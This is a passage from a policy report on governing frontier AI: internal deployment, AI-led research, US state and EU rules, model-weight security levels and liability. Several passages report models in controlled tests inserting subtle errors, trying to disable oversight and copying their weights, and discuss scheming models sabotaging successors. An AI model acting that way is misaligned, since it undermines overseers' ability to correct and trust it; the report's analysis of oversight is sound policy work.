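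Apollo's greatest concern is a model that helps to build its own successor. Progress could speed up until the people in charge can no longer follow the work, because each better model could do better research and produce a still better model. A fault could also pass from one model to the next. Researchers call a model "scheming" if it secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend. If a scheming model wrote the training code for its successor, it could plant flaws there while appearing safe. Stix and colleagues report that in controlled tests, existing models have put subtle mistakes into their answers, tried to disable oversight, and tried to copy what they believed were their own weights to another server. The tests do not show that any model has sabotaged a company's real research.

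Employees and contractors with access to an unrestricted model could also use it for a cyberattack or to work on a biological weapon, or they could tamper with the model itself.

Outsiders are unlikely to notice any of this. When a company releases a product, users complain, researchers probe it and journalists write about it, but internal use produces none of these signals. For the same reason, much of the argument in Apollo's 2025 paper is conjecture, as the paper admits. It found no public evidence about the access that companies gave their internal models.

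*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes the first assessment of risk from internal use across several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that METR found these models to be about two months ahead of the public ones on average.

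The time between a company having a model and releasing it varies widely. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in 2023. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The company announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, and then gave it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to hold back more models as models get better at AI research, because releasing them would help competitors.

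### How much AI research AI now does

The danger from models building their successors depends on how much of the research AI already does, and nearly all the figures on this come from the companies. By May 2026, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*, Anthropic's Claude models had written more than 80 percent of the code merged into its codebase, and its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. These figures are weak evidence of who decides what to build, since an engineer can choose every experiment and still have a model write all the code.

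Anthropic published a more useful measure in September 2026. It reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February, with people still supervising the work. The company acknowledged that its own models made the ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise reflects a change in the work and how much reflects how the models rated it.

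*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) warns that even an accurate company-wide share of AI-led tasks can hide closed loops, meaning lines of research in which AI leads every task. Suppose a company has 100 projects of ten tasks each, and AI leads 260 of the 1,000 tasks. AI could be leading two or three tasks in every project, with people leading the rest, or all ten tasks in 26 projects. The company would report 26 percent in either case. The paper therefore recommends that developers report automation separately for each kind of task and flag any line of research that AI leads from start to finish.

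METR has since studied Anthropic from the inside and concluded that in October 2026 the company was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, summarises the dispute over this finding in *Iron Makes Iron*. Sceptics objected that Anthropic had redacted much of the data from the public version, and that its spending on computing power had grown even faster than its models' abilities. If they are right about the spending, AI researchers may account for little of the speed-up.

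A few days before METR's study appeared, Anthropic told prospective investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI. The statement is better evidence than a blog post because a company can be sued for misleading investors in a filing, though Anthropic committed itself to little by saying "may".

OpenAI aimed to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and said that month that it had done so, by its own measurements. It next aims to build a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. In its October paper, RAND found that no system disclosed so far set its own research agenda or designed its own successors. It also found that no leading laboratory systematically reported how much of its research it had automated or how much computing power it gave to AI-directed experiments.

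Companies have sometimes restricted their own models without a legal order. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had earlier suspended internal use of a model built to work on long tasks. The suspension came after staff had begun using the model. California's SB 53 gave the state no power to order such a suspension.

The published figures also do not commit a company to stopping. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the measures that Anthropic and OpenAI report and found that neither company had proposed a level at which those measures would trigger limits. The paper also criticizes the measures because none shows whether employees still understand the research that AI does for them.

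### What governing internal use involves

A rule has to take effect before employees start relying on a model. The developer would test the model for dangerous abilities and deception while only a small group had access. Stix and colleagues stress the tests for scheming, because a model that deliberately hid its abilities would make the other tests worthless. They expect companies will eventually also have to test whether their safeguards would hold if a scheming model had passed undetected.

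The results would determine who may use the model and what the model may do. A security team might have full access while the sales department had none. The model also needs limits on which company files it can read, what code it can change and whether it can run that code without a person's approval. Stix and colleagues want these permissions to become narrower as models become more capable. Companies have a commercial reason to widen them, because a research agent with broader permissions gets more done.

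Once the model is in use, the company has to record what it does and have someone, or another system, review the records. Reviewers can miss things, so *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures of whether oversight is keeping pace with the research. In one, a company directs an AI system to subvert its research and checks whether the usual oversight catches it. Another records how long defects in finished work went unnoticed and how much human and machine review they had received.

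Somebody must also have the authority to refuse internal deployment. Stix and colleagues suggest a board that makes the final decision and a separate team that runs the day-to-day checks. The board could include outsiders, or a government agency could take its place. An independent board matters because the managers who would otherwise approve internal use often run projects that would benefit from it.

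The last step is to notify an authority. Delaney and colleagues want a company to write a report whenever it puts a substantially more capable or riskier model to internal use, arguing why this is safe. Their template uses three questions from criminal investigation: whether the model has the means to cause harm, shows signs of a motive, and has access that gives it the opportunity. The company would answer the same questions about a malicious employee, but would send those answers to the regulator confidentially, since publishing its defences would help an insider get around them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that governments should learn how a company decides to widen a model's internal use, and what incidents have followed.

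Apollo addressed its recommendations to companies. A legislature that wanted to make the recommendations binding would still have to decide how much testing is enough and which models need it.

### What the state laws require

In the text of California's SB 53 that AGORA reproduces, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, so internal use doesn't trigger the public transparency report that a release does. Five months earlier, Apollo had reviewed more than 20 laws and bills and concluded that "deploy" in most of them could cover more than a public or commercial release. California ruled out that reading and wrote separate duties for internal use.

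Some of those duties concern the framework that every large frontier developer must publish and follow. It must describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews its tests and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally". Kwon and Casper point out that the law does not define "extensively". The word might refer to how many people use the model, for how long, or how far the company relies on the results. A developer could give 200 engineers a new model for a month and still call that use part of development.

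Section 22757.12(d) also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer sets and sends to the office in writing. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

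The clause that lets officials share incident reports does not mention these summaries, and the state's annual public report will cover only incidents. A few officials may therefore be the only people outside the company who read the summaries.

The reporting schedule is slow compared with the pace of development. Mythos Preview went from first internal use to public announcement in six weeks, less than half of one reporting period. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then changes daily in February through retraining and new tools. By March it may be very different, but the company would not have to disclose anything extra if it had classed each change as minor. The state also receives only a summary, without the underlying test data. Because the duty covers "any assessment", the company's own framework largely determines how often and how thoroughly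 it assesses its systems.

The revenue threshold leaves another gap, because only large developers have to publish a framework or send summaries. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up, has said that its only product will be a safe superintelligence, which implies that it will sell nothing until it has built one. A company following that plan could train a model with more than 10^26 operations and use it internally for years without reaching the revenue threshold. A law aimed at internal use should therefore depend on computing power or spending instead of revenue.

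An employee who speaks up is the state's only independent source of information. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It also requires large developers to give them an anonymous channel for raising concerns and monthly updates on any investigation. It does not protect an engineer who works with the model all day but has no such responsibility.

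New York's RAISE Act uses California's wording on frameworks and summaries, with effect from 1 January 2027. It also requires large developers to register with the new office in the Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew every two years. The state will know from the register which companies to ask, but not which models they have. According to Kwon and Casper, the act has no whistleblower protection like California's. Illinois has the same framework clause, and from 2028 its audits will also cover companies' commitments on internal use.

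The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would have required developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and banned those that refused from deploying their models. But it defined "deploy" as providing access outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not have stopped a company that refused from using its models internally.

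| Measure | What it requires for internal use | Who outside the company is informed |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order (revoked) | Reports on training plans, security and test results, whether or not the company released the model | Commerce Department |
| California SB 53 | A framework covering internal use; regular summaries of risk assessments | The public (framework); Office of Emergency Services (summaries) |
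| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | The same, plus registration | The public (framework); state regulators |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | A framework covering internal use; annual audit | The public (framework); the auditor |
| EU Code of Practice (signatories) | Risk assessment throughout the model's life | AI Office, with a detailed report only when the model goes on the market |
| California proposals, November 2026 | Disclosure of computing power spent on automating AI development; possible caps | State government |

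### Whether the EU AI Act covers unreleased models

The EU AI Act distinguishes a model from a system, which is one or more models combined with the software and tools that let them act. Article 2 applies the act to anyone who places an AI system on the European market or "puts it into service" there, but it mentions general-purpose models only where the provider places them on the market. On a plain reading, the act doesn't cover a model that never leaves the company.

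Other provisions support this reading. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Under Recital 97, part of the act's explanatory preamble, the duties on models should not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

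The strongest argument for applying the duties on models to internal use also relies on Recital 97, which says that once a provider has integrated its own model into a system and put that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". As Pistillo explains, putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's "own use in the Union". A model can do little research without tools and permissions, so in practice the company has to build it into a system. Pistillo concludes that the duties could then apply, and Kwon and Casper take a similar view. The European Commission's guidelines also list use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market.

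This argument is plausible but untested, and it relies heavily on a recital, which helps courts interpret a law but is not binding by itself. Much may depend on what counts as "essential". A company that says its models write most of its code would struggle to argue that they are not essential to its products.

Two research exemptions in the EU AI Act complicate its application to internal models. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think this protects, for example, a model built to study a safety problem, but not the use of AI to develop the next commercial model. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a product is on the market or in service. Pistillo reads this as covering work done before employees start using the system.

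Whether the act applies also depends on location. If a Californian company gives a research system to its staff in Paris, the case for applying the act is fairly strong, because the use takes place in the Union. If only staff in San Francisco use the system but they send the results to colleagues in Paris, Article 2(1)(c), which concerns AI output used in the Union, might still cover the company. If neither the system nor its results reach Europe, the act probably does not apply until the company offers the model there.

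The Code of Practice applies only to models already within the act's scope, so it does not settle the dispute. For those models, it goes further than the state laws. Signatories must assess risks throughout a model's life and may develop or use it only if they judge the risks acceptable. The code's definition of "use" includes the signatory's own use, and the code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. A signatory's report on a model must describe how the company has used the model, including in developing other models, and how it plans to use AI to develop the model further over the next six months.

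But that report is due only when the signatory places the model on the market. Until then, according to Kwon and Casper, the AI Office mainly has the company's general safety framework, which describes its procedures but gives no test results for particular models. European officials will therefore learn how a company used a model internally if it later releases the model, but they may learn almost nothing about a model it never releases.

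### California's proposed limits on recursive self-improvement

Existing laws require companies to describe how they manage internal use of their models, but California's November 2026 proposals would let the state restrict it. The Governor of California defines recursive self-improvement as a scenario in which an AI model can design its own successor without human input, and wants the power to cap its development and use. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* says the Government Operations Agency also recommended mandatory reports similar to Anthropic's automation levels.

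A company knows how much computing power it uses, and an auditor could check the figure against the records of its data centres. That makes the figure harder to manipulate than a share rated by the company's own models. But it is difficult to decide what to count. Suppose an AI agent uses one unit of computing power to design an experiment that then uses 99. The company could report that either 1 percent or 100 percent of the total went into automating AI development.

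The definition of recursive self-improvement matters even more for the cap. If it means a model designing its successor without human input, a cap would restrict nothing at present, since RAND found no disclosed system that does this. CalMatters describes the proposal more broadly, as limits on using AI to design AI, which would cover everyday work at every frontier company. The Governor's published summary does not specify how broad the power should be, so the legislature would have to decide.

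Ball supports laws that would keep people in practical control of AI development. But in *Iron Makes Iron*, he objects that fear of recursive self-improvement is leading towards policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as dangerous, although developers have long done this. His employer has an obvious interest in the outcome, but the distinction is useful. A cap on research in which no person makes the important decisions would address the danger Apollo described without stopping engineers from using a model to fix their code.

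Instead of a fixed cap, Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, would specify in advance what level of automation is likely to pose severe risks. If a company exceeded that level, the government would encourage it to move resources away from the riskiest research and towards making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are unsure whether slowing AI development is worth the downsides, but want the government to prepare so that it has the option.

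### Objections and replies

Companies can object that a report on internal use would reveal trade secrets, including what they are researching and how fast they are progressing. California's rules address most of this objection because the summaries stay confidential and companies may redact the frameworks they publish. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* suggests that companies could also publish redacted versions of the summaries, so they would not have to write a separate document for the public.

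Secrecy also makes outside review harder. Critics could not properly assess METR's study of Anthropic because the company had removed so much of the data. An inspector with access to the full records could check a company's claims without publishing its secrets. Four companies have already given METR access to their most capable internal models, so such access is possible, but they did so voluntarily and can refuse next time.

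The objection about speed is stronger, because testing a model before employees can use it delays research, including safety research. Kwon and Casper accept that a badly drawn line between research and use could burden legitimate research. An American company might also fall behind a Chinese competitor that faced no such rule. A law could reduce the delay by letting a small team use a model while testing continues, and by requiring a full assessment only for substantially more capable models. Summarizing assessments that a company already makes would take little time.

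These replies do not work for a cap, because its purpose is to slow some research down. Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro proposed a temporary slowdown of frontier development in 2026, so at least one developer accepts the idea in principle. The AI researcher Gary Marcus dismissed their proposal as "cost-free" rhetoric ahead of the company's stock market listing. Anthropic's conduct under a cap would be better evidence than its statements. Fist and Khan add that any such policy should not put more cautious companies at a systematic disadvantage. A state cap could do so if careful developers obeyed it while others moved their research elsewhere.

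Some sceptics doubt that governments know enough to write good rules. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, written in early 2026, Ball conceded that the public was relying mostly on "faith in the frontier labs", but he opposed safety standards then because he did not believe policymakers could design them well. This is a reason for caution about caps and detailed technical standards, but a much weaker reason to oppose disclosure, which would give policymakers the information they need to design better rules.

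Jurisdiction is harder to establish for internal use than for released products. A state can usually claim authority over a product that its residents use, but an unreleased model has no customers. California is in a good position to claim authority over internal use because some of the largest developers have their headquarters there. New York's act covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, so a company might avoid it by keeping a model away from staff and servers in New York. A developer could also move its research team out of California, though persuading the researchers to move might be expensive.

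Kwon and Casper identify a more basic problem, that an authority may have no power to ask what models a company has until it shows that the law covers them. It can't show that without knowing what the models are. New York's registration requirement partly solves this, and California could easily copy it. Registration would work better if companies had to list each model above the compute threshold, including models still in training, as they did in their reports under Biden's order.

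## Protecting model weights from theft

Access limits, logs and approval boards can't restrict the use of an internal model once someone has copied its weights to a computer outside the developer's control. Biden's order required developers to describe how they protected their weights but set no minimum standard for that protection.

### What a thief gains

Running a frontier model costs far less than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimated that generating text cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that models process. At that price, someone who stole a model's weights could generate at least two billion tokens, or about 1.5 billion words, for $10,000. The thief would also need the model's architecture, the design of its calculations,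 but RAND thought an attacker might infer that from the weights.

A thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and can remove the model's safeguards, many of which are part of the weights. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could distribute the unrestricted model widely, and that a foreign rival could use stolen weights to erase what may be a years-long technological lead.

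According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), stolen weights pose risks similar to those of weights that a developer publishes. However, a thief has no reputation, contracts or legal position to protect, and closed models are on average more capable than open ones.

Someone who steals a model's weights still needs a large number of chips to serve millions of customers, and the stolen copy falls behind as the developer trains newer models. These limits matter more to a commercial rival than to a small group that wants help with one weapon or one cyberattack.

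### RAND's five security levels

To make companies meet a security standard, rather than only report, the law has to specify how much protection is enough, someone has to test whether companies provide it, and failure has to have consequences. RAND's scale addresses the first requirement, because legislators and companies can use it to name a level of protection without listing each safeguard.

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at frontier AI companies. It compiled 38 ways to steal weights, including stolen passwords, faulty software, bribed employees, tampered equipment and armed break-ins. It then estimated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the strongest states, and defined each security level by the class of attacker that a system at that level should withstand.

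| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Kind of protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Ordinary commercial security products and cloud services |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Good practice applied everywhere, with weights kept only on servers |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Few people with access, interfaces that make copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
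| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Critical limits built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, eight independent layers |

SL3 is the first of RAND's security levels meant to protect against insiders. A company at SL2 might stop most outside hackers and still lose its weights to a disgruntled engineer, a risk RAND considered one of the biggest at that level.

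The size of a frontier model gives defenders an advantage. A thief could copy two terabytes of weights in under four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. If hardware limited the connection to one megabit per second, the theft would take about 185 days, giving defenders months to notice it. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits would be extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and seriously disrupt it.

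The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at each higher level. At the highest levels, some believed SL3's measures would stop every attacker, while others believed nothing could seriously hinder the strongest states. Some also said the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impractical.

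### How long the higher levels would take

In 2024, RAND recommended eight urgent steps, including giving fewer people access to the weights, keeping fewer copies of them, and having outside specialists test security by imitating real attackers. It found that frontier developers had not yet fully taken these steps, and thought companies could take most of them within about a year.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, lists 262 specific controls for reaching SL3, adapted from an existing NIST catalogue. The controls address 31 of the most feasible methods of attack, and RAND designed them so that a company could introduce them in stages over six to 12 months. A regulator could use this list much more easily than the general descriptions of 2024.

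SL5 is much further away. In 2024 RAND called it "currently not possible", said it would probably need help from the national security community, and estimated that the defences against the strongest attackers might take around five years to develop and install. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, wants developers to be able to reach the level by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the group's first draft, assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

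The draft would keep the weights in sealed parts of a network that has no outside connections. Each sealed part would sit in a single building, and hardware would limit how much data could leave it. Larger transfers would have to go on encrypted physical media, so a company might not be able to train one model across several distant data centres. The draft also requires security features that current AI chips do not fully provide, and chip makers need years to add them.

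Staff vetting is another obstacle. Thiergart and colleagues say companies may need government help to vet their employees thoroughly enough, possibly under new legal powers. No company could therefore comply on its own with a law that required SL5 today.

The group is starting now mainly because a company may come close to fully automating AI research, which would give rival states a strong incentive to steal or sabotage its models. The first draft also counts an AI model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company as a kind of insider threat, but it contains no measures specifically for this.

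### Attempts to make a standard binding

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to put reasonable administrative, technical and physical protections in place before they began training a covered model. These would have had to guard against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification. They would also have had to suit the model's risks, including the risk from "advanced persistent threats", which are skilled groups, often working for a state, that stay hidden in a network for a long time.

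Under the bill, a court could have found a company's defences unreasonable, so the bill set a legal standard even though it did not name a RAND level. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026. But the bill's financial penalties depended mainly on harm or an imminent threat to public safety, so a careless company that had caused neither would have been less likely to be penalised.

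The Biden administration turned to export controls in its last days. On 13 January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule on advanced chips and model weights. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* says the controls were necessary to protect national security and foreign policy interests. The rule created a new export category for the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 operations. Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains that it also set security conditions for foreign sites where companies stored advanced models or built large computing clusters. Models with freely available weights were exempt.

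Export law gave the administration a stronger legal basis than the Defense Production Act had given Biden's reporting rules, but it also limited what the rule could do. BIS could refuse to let a company send its weights to a poorly protected data centre overseas. But the rule's security conditions set no minimum standard for a developer that kept its weights on a server in the United States, where a foreign spy might still steal them.

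The rule never took full effect. Companies were due to comply with most of it from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply it, promised a formal notice of rescission and said a replacement would follow.

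SB 53 returned to requiring disclosure. According to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's database, a large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorized changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company. The law does not say which attackers these practices must stop, so a developer with weak defences would meet the requirement by describing them honestly.

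The word "unreleased" probably covers the weights of most commercial models, because a company that sells access to a model through a website has released the model but not its weights. If the company later publishes the weights, the practices can no longer protect them.

Developers must also describe in the framework how they approach incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". This could eventually raise security standards. If companies widely adopted RAND's 262 controls, a developer that ignored them would have to publish a framework that compared poorly with its competitors', though the law would still not require it to adopt them.

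Outsiders would struggle to judge the defences from the published framework. A developer may redact details to protect its cybersecurity or trade secrets, as long as it keeps the full version for five years and, where it can do so safely, explains what kind of details it removed and why. Some secrecy is sensible, because a complete description would help a thief. But SB 53 gives no official the power to inspect the full version routinely, so the Attorney General would usually need a whistleblower or a lawsuit to learn that a developer wasn't following the practices it described.

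New York and Illinois copied California's wording on model weights. Starting in 2028, auditors in Illinois will check whether a company follows its framework, including the part on security. An auditor can report that a company did not restrict access as promised, but cannot fail it for promising too little.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The voluntary Code of Practice makes "adequate" more precise. Each signatory must set a security goal that names the attackers its defences should stop, including outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders and any other attackers it expects. It must also take account of its models' current and expected abilities.

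The attackers that every signatory must name are close to those that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop. The code lists security measures in an appendix and lets companies replace them with others that achieve the same objectives. It does not require these measures for a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

| Measure | What it requires for weights | Does it set a level? | Who can check |
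|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order (revoked) | A report on protections | No | Commerce Department, from the report |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Reasonable protections suited to the risk | Yes, in general terms | Yearly outside auditor; Attorney General |
| January 2025 export rule (never enforced) | Licences for exporting the most advanced closed weights; security conditions abroad | Yes, for some foreign sites | Commerce Department |
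| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | A published description that the company must follow | No, the company chooses | Attorney General, without routine inspections |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2028) | The same | No, the company chooses | Yearly outside auditor; Attorney General |
| EU AI Act | Adequate cybersecurity | Yes, in general terms | European Commission |
| EU Code of Practice (signatories) | Defences that meet a stated security goal | Yes, a minimum list of attackers | AI Office |

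The European Commission's power to test models is of limited use here, because testing how a model answers questions reveals little about who can copy its files. It would depend heavily on the company's documents or on security specialists working for the Commission.

### Where developers stand

Companies do not publish audited ratings on RAND's scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some companies had committed to protecting weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, the attackers SL3 is meant to stop, while others had made no public commitment about security. It warned that current protection might not be enough against sophisticated attackers.

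In *Security*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, a specialist guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards a solid SL3, and that a few of the most advanced might have begun work on SL4. The specialist stressed that no company had said this publicly. If the guess is right, SL3 would be a demanding but realistic legal minimum for most frontier developers, and SL4 would be beyond nearly all of them.

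According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there were no known cases of confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though there had been other breaches at leading AI companies, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems. RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. In the first, in March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online after Meta had shared them with approved researchers. The second involved a model by the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. In both cases, people outside the company already had copies, so protecting weights also requires controls on the partners and customers who receive them.

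The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that the weights are safe. RAND notes that most intrusions by highly skilled groups go undiscovered for years, and national security experts told its researchers that the public never hears of the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states. Copying a file also leaves the original in place, so a company may have no reason to suspect a theft. Even if the company discovers one, California does not require it to report the theft unless it led to death or injury.

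A rival can copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In a distillation attack, someone trains another model to imitate a large number of the original model's answers. In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six AI firms based in China of doing this on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The targets were Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Stronger server security would not have prevented it, because the answers left through the companies' ordinary services. Limits on how much one customer can request would help, and RAND includes them at SL3.

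### Anthropic's 2025 commitment under three rules

Anthropic made one of the more specific commitments to protect model weights. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it put into effect its ASL-3 Security Standard, which has more than 100 security controls. ASL stands for AI safety level, Anthropic's own scale, and its numbers do not correspond to RAND's.

Under its policy at the time, Anthropic promised protection against most attackers, including organised criminals and corporate spies. The promise excluded state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic. It also excluded sophisticated insiders, meaning people who had or could request access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic had added the insider exclusion about a week before it put the standard into effect. The promise therefore fell short of RAND's SL3, which covers insiders.

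Under Biden's order, which Trump had already revoked, Anthropic would have complied by describing the controls to the Commerce Department, including the exclusion of some insiders.

SB 53 would make the same promise binding once it appeared in the company's framework. If an engineer copied the weights to an unmonitored server, contrary to the published practices, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million even if nobody stole anything. Lawmakers had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. The exclusion would probably be lawful, since the company must describe how it protects the weights against "internal or external parties" but need not stop all of them. Anthropic could also narrow its promise later if it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

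The Code of Practice, which Anthropic signed after making this commitment, is stricter on this point. A signatory's security goal must cover insider threats, including those from employees who work with the weights. A signatory that left these employees out would have to extend its goal or show that other measures dealt with the same danger, and publishing a justification would not be enough.

None of these rules would have required Anthropic to defend its weights against every state. The code comes closest, because a company that expects a foreign intelligence agency to attack it must include that agency among the attackers its security goal covers. The company decides which attackers to expect, though the AI Office can challenge its decision.

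### Cost and slower research

Strong security takes money and slows people down. At SL3, engineers can no longer open the weights however they like, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. RAND expected SL4 to require much greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience, and some of its experts doubted that those measures were worthwhile. The SL5 Task Force acknowledges in its draft that some forms of training might become impossible at SL5.

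This supports a standard that rises with a model's abilities, as under the European code, but it is a poor argument against SL3, which RAND thinks companies can introduce within a year. A developer whose model is stolen also loses part of its lead, so careful companies benefit from the security they pay for. A binding minimum would protect them from rivals that save money by guarding their weights badly.

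Companies have a strong incentive to protect models that cost them hundreds of millions of dollars, but they would not bear most of the harm if a thief used one against a hospital or a power grid. They will therefore tend to spend less on security than the public would want. RAND similarly warned in 2024 that the judgement of a single company's security team could have consequences far beyond the company.

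### Keeping a standard current

A fixed list of controls can go out of date within a year or two. RAND said that its benchmarks were "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", expected them to need correction, and warned that attackers develop new methods. An AI model that helps a small group of criminals write attack code also makes them harder to stop with defences designed for weaker opponents.

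Legislators can reduce this risk by specifying in law which attackers to protect against and leaving the choice of controls to an agency. A statute might require protection against organised criminals and insiders, and let NIST or a state office publish and revise the measures that meet the requirement. RAND's SL3 controls and the SL5 draft both build on the same NIST catalogue, so an agency would have a starting point. California would need to give a state office this power, because SB 53 leaves even its definitions to the legislature.

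However, a required outcome is harder to check than a list of measures such as two-person approval, because nobody can confirm that a criminal syndicate would fail to steal the weights. The closest substitute is to hire skilled outsiders to attempt the theft, as RAND's benchmark requires at SL3, and give the results to the regulator in confidence. Another RAND study examines the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors, where regulators have long enforced security rules, for lessons that would apply to AI developers.

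A standard for weights also leaves out much of what a rival might want. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes the techniques and design knowledge that make models better. These are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and an employee can pass some of them on in a short conversation. A law that guarded them as tightly as a file would make ordinary research very difficult. Protecting the weights still makes sense, because they are a single large file that a thief can use immediately.

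### Weights that developers publish on purpose

Security rules may achieve little when other companies let anyone download similarly capable models. RAND said there is no value in securing particular copies of a model once it is public, and excluded such models from its study. It added that, before publishing a model, developers should consider whether its risks justify controlling access.

The European code follows the same logic in exempting models less capable than a downloadable one. How much protection a closed model needs depends on how much more capable it is than the best open one, because that difference is what a thief gains. As open models improve, a closed model that once needed strong protection may need less, and developers can spend the effort on newer models.

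A security rule that covers only closed models can also give companies a financial reason to publish dangerous weights. If two companies train equally dangerous models, the one that keeps its weights secret has to pay for guards, audits and isolated servers. The one that publishes its weights has no further security duties and saves that money, even though anyone can now obtain the weights, including the people who would have tried to steal them.

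A legislature could respond by requiring an assessment before a developer publishes a model's weights, with the strictest review for models that add to what anyone can already download. Supporters of open models would object that publication lets independent researchers study them and keeps a few large companies from controlling the technology. In July 2024, the federal government advised against restricting open weights at that time. None of the three American state laws forbids developers from publishing weights. Under the European code, signatories would have to judge the risks acceptable before publishing.

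## Liability for harm

Liability rules determine who pays for harm. If a thief misuses stolen weights, or a developer's own agents break into a stranger's network, the developer may owe money to the state, the victim, both or neither. Expecting to pay can also make developers more careful. Biden's order left the question to existing law, and no American statute has since imposed special liability on frontier developers. People harmed by a model therefore have to use legal claims that courts and legislatures designed for other industries.

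### Claims under ordinary law

Negligence is the most general of these claims. The victim has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that the failure caused a kind of harm the law compensates. Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula in 1947. A company should take a precaution if its burden B is less than the probability P of the harm multiplied by the loss L, or B < PL. If closer monitoring of a test would cost $2 million and lower the chance of a $500 million break-in by one percentage point, it would prevent $5 million of harm on average, so by this formula a company that leaves it out is negligent.

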